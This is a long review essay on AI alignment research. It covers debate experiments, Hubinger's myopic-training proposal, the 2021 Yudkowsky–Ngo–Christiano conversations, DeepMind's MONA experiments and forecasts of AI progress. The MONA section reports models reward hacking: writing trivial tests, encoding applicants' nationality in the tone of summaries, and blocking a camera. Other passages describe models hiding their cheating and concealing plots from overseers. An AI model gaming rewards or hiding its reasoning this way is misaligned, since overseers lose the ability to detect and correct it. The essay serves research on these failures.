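Nobody can yet test debate on questions that only a superhuman AI understands, so researchers have used substitutes. In the most common design, the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't see, and each quotes from it to support an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews these experiments from 2021 to 2024 and reports that debate could beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, because the debaters brought out evidence from the passage. When researchers tested debate on mathematics, coding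 and logic in 2024, the gains over consultancy were smaller.

This pattern matters because quoting from a hidden text only gives the judge missing information, and debate's inventors hoped debate would also help with reasoning the judge can't do alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time and a skilful one can do a lot of damage. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a 2024 experiment found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Another study from that year trained models to debate and added a tougher comparison, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. This was the strongest alternative to debate that the study tried. A fair test of debate therefore has to show that the exchange between the debaters helps the judge more than just hearing both sides.

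*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate helps a weaker judge tell if a stronger model is right more accurately than consultancy does, or than seeing the answer alone. It considers only problems whose answers can be verified, and concludes that debate helps. Debate must do this to work as a training signal, but developers need it least on these problems, since they often have another way to check the answer.

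Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe whichever debater already agreed with them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by accounting for what judges believed beforehand. It covers five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 with language models, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Some experiments pooled several judges' verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested. Debate improved people's judgements, but the results for models were mixed. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%.

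Neither figure is strong evidence. Chance alone would produce a change as large as GPT-5.2's about 4% of the time and one as large as Claude's about 7%, and among 40 experiments we would expect about two results at the 5% level even if debate had no effect. The difference between people and models matters more. Irving and colleagues planned to train models to stand in for human judges in most debates, because human time is expensive. If those models are worse at learning from a debate than the people they replace, training will reward the wrong arguments.

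*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested the gap in ability more directly. It kept the same two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and varied the strength of the judge. The advisers either debated or cooperated, working through their disagreement step by step and giving the judge the result. The cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with the two stronger judges. The suggested explanation is that a strong judge can learn from opposing sophisticated arguments, while a weak one finds an agreed chain of steps easier to follow.

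If this result holds more widely, it counts against debate, which is meant to be most useful when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. But the evidence comes from only one pair of advisers, because the judges tested with a second pair hardly differed in ability. The experiment also kept each judge's ability fixed, whereas Christiano was most optimistic about training in which the source of the reward becomes smarter along with the model.

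The cooperative format also has a serious weakness, because two models could agree on a consistent story in which both are lying. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it for this reason. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow, but neither debater would have a reason to expose the lie.

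## Myopic training: whether short-sighted systems can do far-sighted work

Hubinger wanted a model that would have no reason to lie, rather than one whose lies a second model would have to expose, as in debate. He posted his plan as evhub in November 2021, in response to Yudkowsky's chat with anonymous invitees about how to prevent catastrophe. Hubinger was also fairly pessimistic about humanity's chances, but he thought ordinary machine learning offered a clear path with no fundamental obstacles. He expected any story as specific as his to be wrong in its details. But he argued that if he could tell one at all, people knew some ways to succeed and had a lot of hard work to do, which was better than having no idea how to begin.

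### Why a short-sighted model would not deceive

A model that deceives its developers usually gives something up now to get something later. Suppose a model predicts that an honest answer today will reveal a fault and lead its developers to retrain it. A misleading answer would lose it 1 point today but save it 10 points in future. Misleading them therefore gains the model 9 points if it counts all its points, but loses it 1 if it counts only today's. Hubinger's kind of myopia is stricter, because the model's only objective would be to match HCH's answer, regardless of any effect on the world, even an immediate one.

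Yudkowsky asked why such a model wouldn't try to get more computing power so that it could imitate HCH better. Hubinger replied that an objective defined on actions gives the model no reason to. He cited a proof by the researcher Alex Turner that the usual incentive to gain power disappears when an objective scores a history of actions and observations instead of the state of the world. The model would also need a robust "Cartesian boundary", meaning a stable idea of where its own action ends and the world begins, whatever else it learned. Hubinger thought any powerful model would understand the world well enough to have one.

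Hubinger acknowledged some loopholes. Copies of a model that act at different times reason alike, so one might make a sacrifice for another, assuming the others would do the same. A model might also rewrite itself into a different kind of agent, or start other agents that care about the future. Hubinger thought these problems were not very hard, because a decision theory called LCDT already solved them. An LCDT agent assumes that its choices can't influence any other agent.

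Joe Collman, another commenter, agreed that LCDT removed the dangerous incentives but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful". To imitate HCH, a model has to simulate people, and people are agents. An LCDT model would therefore assume that the simulated people could not be affected by anything it changed elsewhere in the simulation, and would reason very badly about what they would do. Hubinger doubted that the final solution would look much like LCDT, because LCDT needs a definition of "agent", which makes it less simple than he wanted.

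### Short-term rewards and short-term aims

Rewarding a model for one action at a time doesn't guarantee that its aims will be short-term. A language model learns to predict one token at a time, yet it can write a coherent essay. Similarly, a model that is rewarded separately for each answer might develop a lasting aim and answer well because good answers protect that aim.

Ngo raised this problem in the comments. A model that learns to imitate HCH has to do long-term planning anyway, so he thought it would more naturally adopt HCH's long-term goals than the odd goal of imitating HCH. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. He used myopia to describe the kind of model he wanted, and had a separate plan for getting it.

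That plan relies on transparency tools. Early in training, before the model is capable of deception, developers would use the tools to check whether its basic structure fits the description of a myopic agent, and would steer training until it did. Every later step of training would have to keep the model myopic. This is an induction like Christiano's, but it preserves myopia instead of corrigibility. The model might carry out the later training itself, using the same tools.

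Once developers had a powerful model that did not deceive, they could test it in the ordinary way, by looking for situations in which it behaved badly and retraining it. Good behaviour in tests would be evidence of good behaviour in similar situations, because the model would not be pretending. A commenter, leogao, explained that this is appealing because a model with the wrong aim can easily escape notice if it tries to, but is much less likely to do so by luck.

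Hubinger expected the transparency tools to be the hardest part. He made the problem easier by not requiring them to detect a model that was already deceiving its developers, which he thought would run into fundamental obstacles. But Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Hubinger's post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that training makes the model more capable, and the more capable version might be deceptive. The tools aren't guaranteed to work on such a model. DiGiovanni asked why developers would need myopia if they had some other way to rule out deception.

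Hubinger's post partly answers this by requiring the tools to work on every model that a single training step could produce from a myopic one. This is enough if the steps are small and deception never appears in a single step, but that assumption is close to what the induction was supposed to establish.

The plan also depends on the leading laboratory adopting the method and the others copying it, as they copied the recipe for large language models. Quintin Pope replied that they copied that recipe because it gave the best results, and doubted that they would copy one that performed worse. Hubinger answered that laboratories want aligned systems for any practical use, so alignment is part of what "best results" means.

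### Far-sighted results need far-sighted reasoning

Yudkowsky compared the search for a capable class of agents that never deceive to the fable in which mice agree that the cat should wear a bell but none of them can put it on. He found the later steps uninteresting by comparison. He asked how a myopic system could design a "nanosystem", a set of microscopic machines, for a pivotal act. The machines would have to produce particular effects over hours and days, so something would have to work out those effects in advance. Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered whether the system's parts were short-sighted, since transistors don't contain models of the future either.

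The commenter TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in having specific far-reaching effects must have reasoned about far-reaching effects. A large group of short-sighted reasoners that produced such plans would therefore either contain far-sighted members or be far-sighted as a whole. Yudkowsky endorsed this reading.

Turner later suggested why the law might hold. Someone who can reach the shop whichever of two roads is closed must change route depending on which one it is. A pivotal act requires a plan that works despite many such obstacles, which may include people trying to shut the AI down.

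Hubinger accepted the law but said it did not apply to his proposal, which had "no big assemblage, just one single myopic optimizer". The model would use whatever powerful reasoning it had to work out what HCH would do, without itself being made up of many members as HCH is. He suggested that TekhneMakre imagine a model imitating Hubinger himself, which raises the same questions about myopia without involving a group.

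John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the group was irrelevant. As he understood Yudkowsky, a pivotal act is a problem with inherently long time horizons, and a myopic solver can't solve it. If the solver gets around this by imitating HCH, the foresight must come from HCH, which is then either dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough.

Hubinger replied that HCH was probably safe but agreed that it was likely too weak. He therefore proposed giving the myopic model a stronger target. In a method called imitative generalisation, the model would output the hypothesis *h* that maximises

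*P*(*h*) × *P*(data | *h*)

where *P*(*h*) is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis beforehand and *P*(data | *h*) is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. HCH would only have to judge the hypothesis, not think of it. Another candidate was market making, his own variant of debate, though he suspected that a model in that scheme would learn to exploit human approval.

The commenter dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, compared these additions to extra gears on a perpetual-motion machine, which make the impossible step harder to find but don't remove it. A model that closely imitates a powerful process will copy any tendency the process has to deceive, while a loose imitation will probably lose the abilities that made the process worth imitating. Hubinger accepted that a faithful imitation of a deceiver would deceive, and said the solution was to imitate something that doesn't. Developers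 couldn't run HCH instead, because it would be far too inefficient.

If the safety came from HCH, dxu asked, what did myopia add? Steven Byrnes, another researcher, offered an answer without endorsing it. HCH is an idea, so somebody has to train a real model to approximate it. That training can introduce aims that HCH never had, and myopia is meant to keep them out.

### Copies of Bob

Edouard Harris tried to restate the dispute using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. If engineers could run a copy of Bob's brain a million times faster, they could give him a million years to think of a pivotal act in one calendar year. Since they can't copy his brain, they might train a model to imitate what he does. Harris took Yudkowsky's objection to be that nobody could find a Bob they trusted enough.

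Yudkowsky corrected him. He expected the world to end many years before anyone could copy Bob well enough to do the work of an army of Bobs. Any earlier copies would be imperfect and would kill everyone if they did vast amounts of work. Harris then suggested that even random copying errors would be fatal, and that anyone able to eliminate them would already have built an AGI, but somebody else would have built one by an easier route years before. "Closer, yeah", Yudkowsky answered. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a faithful simulation of Bob, though he expected schemes based on HCH to fail long before that.

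Hubinger agreed that this was a good objection to simply training a model to behave like Bob and then amplifying it. Such a model might have an unrelated aim that happened to make it act like Bob. He wanted a model that was actually trying to do what an amplified Bob would do, and a way to check that it was.

### Whether the objection still applies

The conservation law doesn't refute Hubinger's proposal, because the law concerns a system's reasoning and his claim was about its aims. A model can in principle look far ahead with the sole aim of making an accurate prediction, as a person might when predicting a chess master's next move.

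Wentworth's version is harder to answer. Hubinger still needed a target that was both safe to imitate and capable enough for a pivotal act, and he conceded that his main example probably wasn't capable enough. The alternatives were only sketches. Yudkowsky's point about timing also applies if a myopic model would take much longer to develop than an ordinary one.

A model that can predict far-sighted plans also has most of what it needs to make its own. TekhneMakre argued that to imitate Hubinger, a model would have to organise its own thinking and reason about distant consequences, and so would already be trying to do more than imitate him. TekhneMakre expected that such a system would, by default, start pursuing some of those consequences and then deceive anyone who got in the way. Hubinger agreed that this might happen by default, but not that it had to. He thought LCDT showed that a pure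 imitator was possible, and that the hardest part of his plan was stopping training from turning the model into a schemer.

By the end of the thread, the dispute was more about whether anyone could train a myopic planner than whether one could exist. Ngo doubted that myopia would be any easier to train than obedience. Hubinger replied that people already knew how to build at least weak myopic optimisers, whereas nobody could build an optimiser of any strength that obeyed humans. Ngo asked which myopic optimisers Hubinger meant and got no answer in the thread.

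### Getting the foresight from the overseer

The conservation law also holds if people do the far-sighted reasoning themselves. In the same comments, Donald Hobson imagined engineers using a computer to search every arrangement of 100 atoms for the one that best transmits a turning force, then running a similar search for a logic gate. The engineers would plan the machine and use the program to solve one small problem at a time.

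Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to train models on a similar principle. The team worked at Google DeepMind and included Rohin Shah and Ian Goodfellow. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the total reward from that point on:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA instead maximises

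*r*₁ + *A*₁

where *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *A*₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described the aim as getting agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that people can predict, even if people can't tell when an agent is doing something bad.

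The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through several actions that only work together. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model wrote them. The model scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not seen.

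In another experiment, the model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone. The researchers had labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English one "reject". Income and expenses predicted the label only 70% of the time. A right answer scored one point and a wrong one minus one, so an honest model could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

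The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA scored close to the honest limit, and changing applicants' nationalities hardly affected its decisions.

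In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and ordinary reinforcement learning still produced hidden signals. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A model can therefore come to hide its reasons without being penalised for what it writes, although such a penalty apparently did lead to hiding in Google's accident with Gemini.

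The third experiment, which involved more steps, used a simple agent on a four-by-four grid that had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earned 1 point and each move lost 0.01, so even if blocking the camera took ten extra moves, the agent would lose only 0.1 points and gain 1. The agent learned to block the camera when training took enough future moves into account, but not with MONA. Training with MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

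### What MONA gives up

In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which real overseers would not have. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, closer to the horizon at which it learned to cheat. Even when the approval was very noisy, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating.

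The overseer also has to avoid judging by results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a separate, fixed model made after reading each summary. The model in training soon learned to sway those decisions through its tone, and nationality again influenced the outcome. The same could happen if an overseer used a prediction market, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score. An amplified overseer would have to judge whether a plan was good, not just predict how well it would score.

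This restriction limits what a model can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players were baffled at first and only later saw that it was brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach a model to play it, because an overseer would not have seen its value in advance. The model can still surpass its teacher. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA in theory produces a policy that scores at least as well as the expert's. Like Christiano, Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers to recognise good plans that they could not have made themselves. But Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would depend on knowledge people lack, and MONA does not reward plans whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

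Myopic training also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A model still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current action. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough that they can judge it and it can't do serious damage, which may be difficult with a very capable model.

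MONA removes a reason to learn long-term schemes, but it doesn't ensure that the model has no long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, cite Ngo's 2020 post against myopic training and accept that a model with a strong character of its own might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. MONA covers only the training half of Hubinger's plan, because it doesn't include a way to check what the model cares about. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where developers can usually detect and correct cheating, and describe it as a tool for much more capable ones.

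Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took up the question of where the approval would come from in practice. He replaced the perfect approval in the grid experiment with two small models that had learned from examples, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating. The difference between their predictions served as the approval. The first two rows below come from data that the original team released, and the last from Heath's best run with learned approval:

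| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The cheating did not return with learned approval, but the agent usually failed to do the task at all. Heath blames too little training. His best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent had little chance to learn either the task or the trick with the camera.

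## Gradual progress and the first critical try in the 2021 conversations

Experiments like the camera and boxes one are useful only if developers have time to learn from them before AI becomes too dangerous to experiment with. In 2021 the argument moved from particular schemes to whether developers would get that time. On 14 September, in a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares suggested that one point of disagreement was whether to expect a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", in which people could study AI and learn to align it before it could do great harm. He also asked whether AI from that period could end the danger. If it could, people might never have to align a more frightening system unaided.

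### Whether a pivotal act takes a dangerous planner

When Ngo and Yudkowsky began talking on 5 September, Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful because he expected AI to be doing most of the work by then. Yudkowsky wanted to know what that AI would do. He expected only a few groups to have AGI at first, for two years at most, and thought one of them would have to use that time for a pivotal act. His standard example was building microscopic self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that trains AI. He thought this example conveyed how much power a pivotal act needs, but he wasn't proposing it and said he had a more manageable act in mind.

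Ngo suggested having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than having it design microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

Ngo hoped that an AI trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", however a system does it. To melt every GPU, a system has to search for a sequence of actions that would do so in a complicated world. He called this search consequentialism and argued that a system good at it would also find actions that stop people from interfering. He compared such a system to an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but its outputs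 might well kill the people who built it.

Ngo pointed to GPT-3, which could do many reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing goals. He also thought people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, whereas training on mathematics or science would reward it much less. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution and machine learning differ in these ways, but he expected abilities learned for one task to carry over to others. He argued that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wants it to. Similarly, evolution rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint and outwitting one another, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear power plants.

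Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. Suppose aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He thought a shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns might produce the proof without becoming dangerous. Science seemed harder to him because people have to understand and judge the results, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than an active scientist, but he could think of no pivotal act it could perform.

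So Yudkowsky allowed that some superhuman systems might be fairly safe. He thought those systems would be too limited to save the world.

### Ngo's safer designs

Ngo looked for something in between, such as an AI that does excellent experiments for a few days but loses track of what it is doing after a week because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky counted limits like this among the obvious precautions, but noted that Transformer-XL, a language model trained with an attention span of about 380 tokens, turned out to work with about 4,000. He also asked what people would do with an AI weakened in this way, and joked that he could supply a perfectly safe rock if a rock were enough to save the world.

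Ngo then asked about a planner that writes its plans down for people instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky saw little difference between an AI that sends DNA sequences to a laboratory and one whose operators retype the same sequences into an email. He was more interested in a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, which he agreed would be noticeably less dangerous. But training might not produce a system whose goals concern only hypothetical situations, and a plan that would corrupt its readers in an imagined world might also corrupt the real people who read it. Anyone could also make the planner dangerous by giving it the real situation as its next problem.

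Ngo wondered whether training could at least produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that a system which designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. In a project that takes the equivalent of a century of thought, 1% is a year. He was slightly more open to a system that designs such machines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general understanding of people. He thought such a system might be possible, but he didn't know how to build one, and he expected an easier and more dangerous design to come first.

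Later that month Ngo wrote that programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding without becoming generally intelligent, and that he expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. He mostly feared systems rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich environments, which he expected to arrive later, after AI trained on bounded tasks had changed the situation. Yudkowsky agreed that bounded tasks were safer in one sense, but he attributed this to the bounds, not to human feedback. He also doubted that iterated amplification would exist before the world ended.

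Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on the premise that only a drastic act would be enough, which is partly a judgement about politics. Ngo had suggested milder acts, such as monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together, or producing evidence alarming enough for leaders to slow AI down. He guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that the two countries could stop any other from becoming a leader in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought the effort would be closer to that of the First World War.

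In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. Each would reduce the risk a little, so none would have to be decisive. He also thought governments would correctly see a company able to destroy everyone's chips as a threat to their existence. If he is right, Yudkowsky's choice between safe systems and useful ones is much less stark.

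### Smooth or abrupt progress

On 14 September, Christiano and Yudkowsky began arguing about the pace of AI progress. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially the technology for AGI, and that developers only had to scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades. He expected its effect on the world to grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He expected the discovery to come as a surprise, and the technology to advance very quickly to the point where it could save or destroy the world.

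This matters a great deal for Christiano's scheme. In the example of the town's water plants, a group that puts eleven hours of thought into each verdict can reasonably judge a model whose answers are worth six hours of thought. If a new method suddenly produced a model worth a thousand hours, the same group would be far outmatched, and there would be no intermediate model to strengthen it. Gradual progress makes it possible for an overseer to stay ahead, but it doesn't ensure that amplification works or that small errors in alignment won't build up from one model to the next.

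Yudkowsky's best-known example of an abrupt change was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which evolution crossed quickly, producing an enormous increase in ability. Ngo thought culture explained most of that increase. Humans have bigger brains and some small adaptations that help them learn from one another, and they grow up surrounded by accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees had no such culture, so evolution hardly selected them for inventing things. AI learns from human culture from the start, so Ngo saw no reason to expect a similar leap. His explanation is plausible, but it removes only one argument for an abrupt change, and some other advance could still cause such a change.

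Yudkowsky admitted that events had already surprised him. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI could become far more capable by improving itself. Instead, developers made rapid progress without self-improvement, by using thousands of chips. Ngo took this as a reason to be less confident in abstract arguments about AI. Yudkowsky replied that his argument still held for an AI that is already very capable and has escaped control. He said he had failed to consider that something more ordinary might happen first.

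By 2022 Christiano had a more detailed picture. He expected AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve it, getting gradually better at this work without crossing any special threshold. He expected developers to keep training models as the models became more intelligent, so alignment would never have to survive one drastic change from weak to strong. He also doubted that a model could conceal great abilities for long, because training selects for impressive results. He therefore expected models that could do slightly less impressive things to appear before one that could design microscopic machines.

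Christiano expected progress to be gradual but still fast. He thought that once AI was having a large impact, the world would probably become unrecognisable within years, and he saw a real chance that it would take only months.

### The first critical try

Even if abilities grow smoothly, there will be a first time that an AI can defeat the people overseeing it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected everyone to die because people could not do certain dangerous things correctly "on the very first try", when one mistake would be fatal, and before easier and more dangerous methods spread. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, people could build even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. Scientists normally find such methods by failing many times, but here a single failure might kill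 everyone.

In his reply, Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards they can't yet meet for understanding networks, and work on open theoretical questions. They can also study deception directly, by producing models that behave well in order to mislead their developers and testing ways to detect them.

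How much gradual progress helps depends on whether faults can appear early. If a fault appears in one of every hundred trials with a weak model, 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if it appears only when a model could succeed at a takeover, no number of trials with a weak model will reveal it. Researchers can still try to simulate that opportunity, but the model may recognise the test.

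People could also draw the wrong lesson from a failure they do see. In written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took part in the discussions, Yudkowsky imagined a young AI that plots openly because it hasn't yet realised it should hide its plans. Its operators train it until the visible signs disappear and then congratulate themselves, although the AI may only have learned to conceal its plotting.

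Later experience supports part of each argument. In Google's accident with Gemini, the model learned not to mention its cheating, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's story. But the researchers noticed this in a small run that harmed nobody and could warn others, which is the kind of lesson Christiano said people could learn in advance.

Christiano's reply is sound, because developers can have only one chance at the final test and still be able to practise for it, but they may not use that practice. He thought companies would be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it before they went further. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but did not make the science much harder.

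### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on and found one fairly clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this annual contest, school students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth under his definition, below 4%.

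They didn't stake money. Christiano proposed to score the forecasts by how much probability each had given to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

of credit, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about 1.1 times as much weight. When a commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong a response, Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds much less, since neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

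In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's announcement that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met every condition of the bet, but it met the time limits. Yudkowsky had clearly made the better forecast, though he too had given a probability well below 50%.

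Christiano's other forecast fared better in 2025, because neither model solved the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had noted this weakness beforehand, pointing out that four contests gave AI four chances at an easy set of problems, and he had been more confident about the hardest problems.

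The bet also tested the speed of progress more than its smoothness. AI could reach a gold medal earlier than Christiano expected through a series of small improvements, or later than Yudkowsky expected through one sudden leap. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said nothing comparable about abrupt progress. One commenter said in 2025 that they had lost track of the original disagreement.

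Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a better test. Christiano offered a 25% chance that, mainly because of automation, the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world looked too close to leave room for four such years. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled in time, but found no clean example. Yudkowsky's forecast from the September conversation can't be checked in advance either. He gave a less than 10% chance of being saved by a "miracle", his word for a surprise that his own model of AI didn't allow for.

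### How fast AI has improved since

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is about threefold growth a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

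The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress.

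Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated the pace. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, a new model's was estimated at 12 hours (with a plausible range of 5 to 66). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls her forecasts much too conservative.

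This record fits Christiano's picture of gradual progress better than a sudden jump. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those of models released two and a half months apart differ by a factor of about 1.6, and an overseer made from several copies of the older model might keep up with the newer one. But at that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, which leaves people little time to study each model's failures, and Christiano had spoken of scaling over decades.

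The trend is also most informative about work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. If AI becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at judging arguments, overseers will get less help from it than Christiano hoped.

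### A sharp break in one measure

Progress does look abrupt on one recent measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, using text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

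gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of delayed research may have arrived at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. Nearly all of that improvement came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that the measure leaves out these gains.

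Two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss doesn't capture. The break is therefore poor evidence that AI suddenly became much more capable, but it shows that a trend which held for years can change within months. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

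The development of these models only partly matched what each man expected in 2021. Yudkowsky suspected that stacking more layers would not by itself lead to "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". Developers did need more than larger text predictors, but they mostly added reinforcement learning rather than the kind of surprising new design he had in mind. The technology behind GPT-3 carried over, as Christiano expected, but scaling it up was only part of the work.

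### What the record leaves untested

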